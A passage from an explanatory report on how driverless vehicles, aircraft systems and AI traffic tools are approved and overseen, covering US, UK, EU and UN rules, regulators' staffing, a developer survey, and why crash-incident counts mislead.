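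Every mile adds to the crash record, but the cities where the cars are new have the least data. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of Waymo's published miles, although its taxis served 14 cities by September.

### Who has to approve a vehicle

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without waiting for NHTSA, which may test them later and order a recall if it finds a defect. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and headlights, but not how well an automated driving system drives. Representative Bob Latta, who wants Congress to change this, said that "there is currently no federal framework for autonomous vehicles", according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

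States and cities can fill part of the gap. California requires permits, which let its DMV take Waymo's cars off freeways in November. Washington, D.C., allows only tests with a human at the wheel. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026) describes a bill that would let driverless taxis operate there by 2028, with a limit of 800 across all companies. Waymo had driven more than 300,000 test miles in the city by July. Waymo's benchmark for its other cities implies that human drivers would have had about one injury crash over that distance, so the local tests provide little evidence about safety, and the council would have to rely mainly on evidence from elsewhere.

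European countries use type approval, in which a government authority examines a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. Since 2022, the EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which at first covered only small production runs.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires approval in advance. A named company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act gives inspectors power to investigate incidents and makes it a crime for a company to mislead the authorities about safety. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

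Approval in advance requires a company to show its evidence to a regulator that can still refuse. At that stage nobody has driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed to show how safe the cars are, so the regulator mostly judges the company's safety case. Approval also doesn't guarantee that the company is honest. Authorities in Europe and America approved Volkswagen's diesel cars before independent road tests helped expose the company's cheating on emissions. If every software update needed a new approval, the delay could also keep a dangerous fault on the road for longer.

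### The UN regulation

A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must provide a safety case, a company-wide safety management system, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. They must also monitor their vehicles in service and report what they find. The rules cover cars, buses, lorries and some smaller vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

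UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which uses average drivers. But without a measured crash rate for competent drivers, each authority will need to decide what evidence is enough.

Connected Automated Driving and UN News both expected the regulation to take effect within about a month. However, countries have six months to object from the formal notice, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, so the regulation can take effect on 30 January 2027 at the earliest. Blocking it would require objections from more than a fifth of the 62 member countries, or at least 13, and all those that voted in June were in favour. If Waymo drives four million miles a week, its total will have reached about 390 million by 30 January.

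Before the vote, UN officials argued that their rules were ahead of the technology. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted them, said that settling the rules first was in line with earlier advances in motoring, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. The working party met its mid-2026 target. The claim to be ahead is fair for most of Europe, where few driverless taxis operate, but not for China or the United States.

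A country's obligations also depend on which agreement it has joined. Under a 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, which saves manufacturers money but makes every member depend on the weakest approval authority. The United States, Canada and China are not members. They voted for a version of the rules under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists much the same duties in that version, including a safety case and monitoring after release. A government that votes in favour must consider the rules at home but need not adopt them, so the American vote puts no new duty on Waymo or Tesla.

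### American rules still in draft

Neither of the two relevant bills in Congress had become law by the start of December 2026. The broader one, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require federal safety standards by September 2027. It passed a committee vote by 12 to 11 in February.

The other, the BUILD America 250 Act, is a highway bill with a section on driverless trucks. The 62–2 vote reported in Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) was in a committee, despite the headline, and the bill never reached the full House. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend the existing law and leave the matter to the next Congress, which meets in January. The new members may start from scratch.

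The truck bill would keep self-certification but require a safety case showing that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The case would have to cover specific abilities, including recognising school buses and emergency vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the standard might not exist until mid-2029.

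The SELF DRIVE Act would also create a national store of crash data. According to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026), companies would have to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, involved a pedestrian or similar road user, or left a vehicle needing a tow. These criteria would not cover a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything. The bill would bar states from requiring the same crash data or passing laws that "prohibit in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of automated driving systems. Depending on how courts read that phrase, the bill could restrict the state powers that have lately produced the fastest responses.

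NHTSA can write rules without a new law, and in July the Trump administration was working on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's list of planned federal rules describes an early step, in which NHTSA would ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving. NHTSA expects eventually to identify abilities that it can check with objective, repeatable tests.

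The agency has moved further on removing old requirements. In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In October it proposed easing some lighting rules and setting a standard for optional cyan lamps that identify automated vehicles (Legal 500, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, 2026). These changes are reasonable in themselves, since a brake pedal is no use in a car without a driver. They are also much easier to write than a driving test for software, which helps explain why they came first. But companies will probably be free to sell cars without brake pedals before there is any federal test of how those cars drive.

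### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to cars and aircraft only through the rules for each industry, but it applies directly to critical infrastructure. Its high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that controls traffic signals could therefore be high-risk under the Act, while software that drives a car is regulated through type approval. The list does not include air-traffic routing, which aviation law covers, or weather forecasting.

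In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for listed uses, including road traffic, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A city can therefore install an AI traffic system in early 2027, before the supplier has to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

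The delay may also have a longer-term effect, because a later start lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The Act generally exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless someone changes their design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are exempt only until 2030.

The postponement has little immediate effect on cars and aircraft, because their own regulators still decide what to approve. The European Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. Lawmakers had set the original dates before those standards were finished.

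### Inspectors

All of these systems depend on officials who can understand the evidence. In December 2020 the GAO reported that the US Department of Transportation had identified most of the skills it needed to oversee automated technologies, but had not fully assessed whether its staff had them. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that NHTSA's defect investigators were missing the agency's own deadlines.

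Reuters reported in 2025 that departures would cut NHTSA's staff by 28%, from 772 to 555. Waymo's total mileage grew almost fivefold between January 2025 and June 2026. Comparing these figures overstates the gap between oversight and deployment, because most NHTSA employees don't work on automated driving, and a single investigation of shared software covers every car that runs it. But the number of difficult cases has grown. By November 2026 the agency was examining Waymo's school-bus repair and the Santa Monica collision, as well as Tesla's Autopilot repair, Full Self-Driving and the Cybercab.

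Such inquiries can take years. NHTSA opened one into the Autopilot repair in April 2024 and has apparently not finished it, while drivers have kept using the system.

The FAA has more experience approving complicated machines in advance, but it authorises manufacturers' own employees to do much of the certification work. The inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first 737 MAX crash. A neural network would be harder for an outsider to assess than MCAS, which followed fairly simple written rules.

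Regulators can leave good data unused. After the collision near Reagan National in January 2025, the NTSB found records of 85 especially close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in a little over three years, a pattern the FAA had not acted on. That case did not involve AI, but driverless fleets and routing tools will produce far more data than helicopter traffic does, and agency staff will have to analyse it.

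None of these findings shows how well today's inspectors can judge a machine-learning system. The 2020 audit comes closest, but it is six years old. Staffing has plausibly fallen behind, but the evidence comes more from cuts and unfinished investigations than from any recent test of inspectors' expertise.

### What developers say they check

Surveys of engineers could show how much checking happens before a regulator gets involved. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports on an anonymous online survey with 129 respondents, of whom 110 had worked with autonomous systems or with a related method of designing software from models. Far fewer people answered the later questions.

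Of 41 respondents, 24% said their system had gone through certification. Of the 32 who answered a question about whether the autonomous functions specifically had been checked, 56% said yes, 22% said no, and the rest said it didn't apply. These shares look alarming because nearly half of those surveyed worked on systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The survey's results are weak evidence about 2026. The researchers ran it in spring 2019, before the main standards for autonomous systems came out. Space projects made up 40% of the sample, compared with 16% for aviation and 9% for cars, and many spacecraft have no regulator to certify them. Only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning. With 32 answers, the true share who checked the autonomous functions could be anywhere from about 40% to 75% because of chance alone. The team is now repeating the survey, and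 the new results should be more useful.

The survey's finding on code reuse may be less dated than the others. Most respondents reused a substantial part of their code, but only 19% said they had specifically checked the reused parts. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in a similar way, when an existing feature interacted with new prediction software.

### Why incident counts mislead

At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its cars would have about two such crashes a month at their average mileage for the 15 months to January 2025, and 11 a month at their mileage in early 2026. Someone who counted news stories could conclude that the cars had become five times as dangerous even if their crash rate had not changed.

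Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported to NHTSA changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. A total that includes such minor collisions reflects reporting rules more than danger.

Abraham and colleagues tested how well the AI Incident Database, a public database that relies mostly on media reports, tracks the real number of autonomous-vehicle crashes. It listed 75 incidents involving these vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. The team compared its monthly totals from 2019 onwards with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22.

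The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for late news coverage raised this only to 0.20. The researchers also used each source separately to sort each month into a phase, such as rapid expansion or a steady level of harm. The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The database is still useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but it can't show whether they are becoming more common.

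When Abraham and colleagues divided the incidents by miles driven, the rate appeared to fall while the count stayed flat. They take this as a sign that the incidents reflect growing use rather than growing danger. That may be right, but a decline of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't show that the cars became safer.

They also suggest that experts can fill gaps by assuming that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous. Waymo's August 2025 software introduced the school-bus fault, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on that assumption. A falling incident rate can also be misleading. If incidents per mile fall by half while mileage grows fivefold, the vehicles are safer, but police and fire crews have two and a half times as many incidents to deal with.

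### Who holds the evidence

The National Academies recommend that separate teams build and check a learned system, and that the checking team collect its own test data. Except in weather forecasting, few people outside the developer or operator can run this kind of check. The FAA is in the most awkward position because it both uses SMART and regulates aviation, although a separate office within the agency oversees air-traffic safety.

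| Sector | Who produces the safety evidence | Who may inspect it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | The companies; insurers and IIHS reanalyse some of it | NHTSA and the NTSB; state permit authorities; in Europe, type-approval authorities before sale | Crash reports and recall notices; driverless mileage from Waymo only; no complete safety case for a given software release |
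| Aircraft | Manufacturers, including employees who act for the regulator | The FAA or EASA, before approval | Standards, guidance and accident reports; little of the evidence behind an approval |
| Air-traffic routing (SMART) | The FAA and its supplier | The FAA's own safety office; the GAO and the inspector general, usually afterwards | A count of rerouted flights and average savings; no safety assessment by early December 2026 |
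| Weather forecasting | Weather services, developers and outside researchers | Anyone who can use the archives; no regulator has to approve a model | Many forecasts, the observations to score them against, and some of the models |
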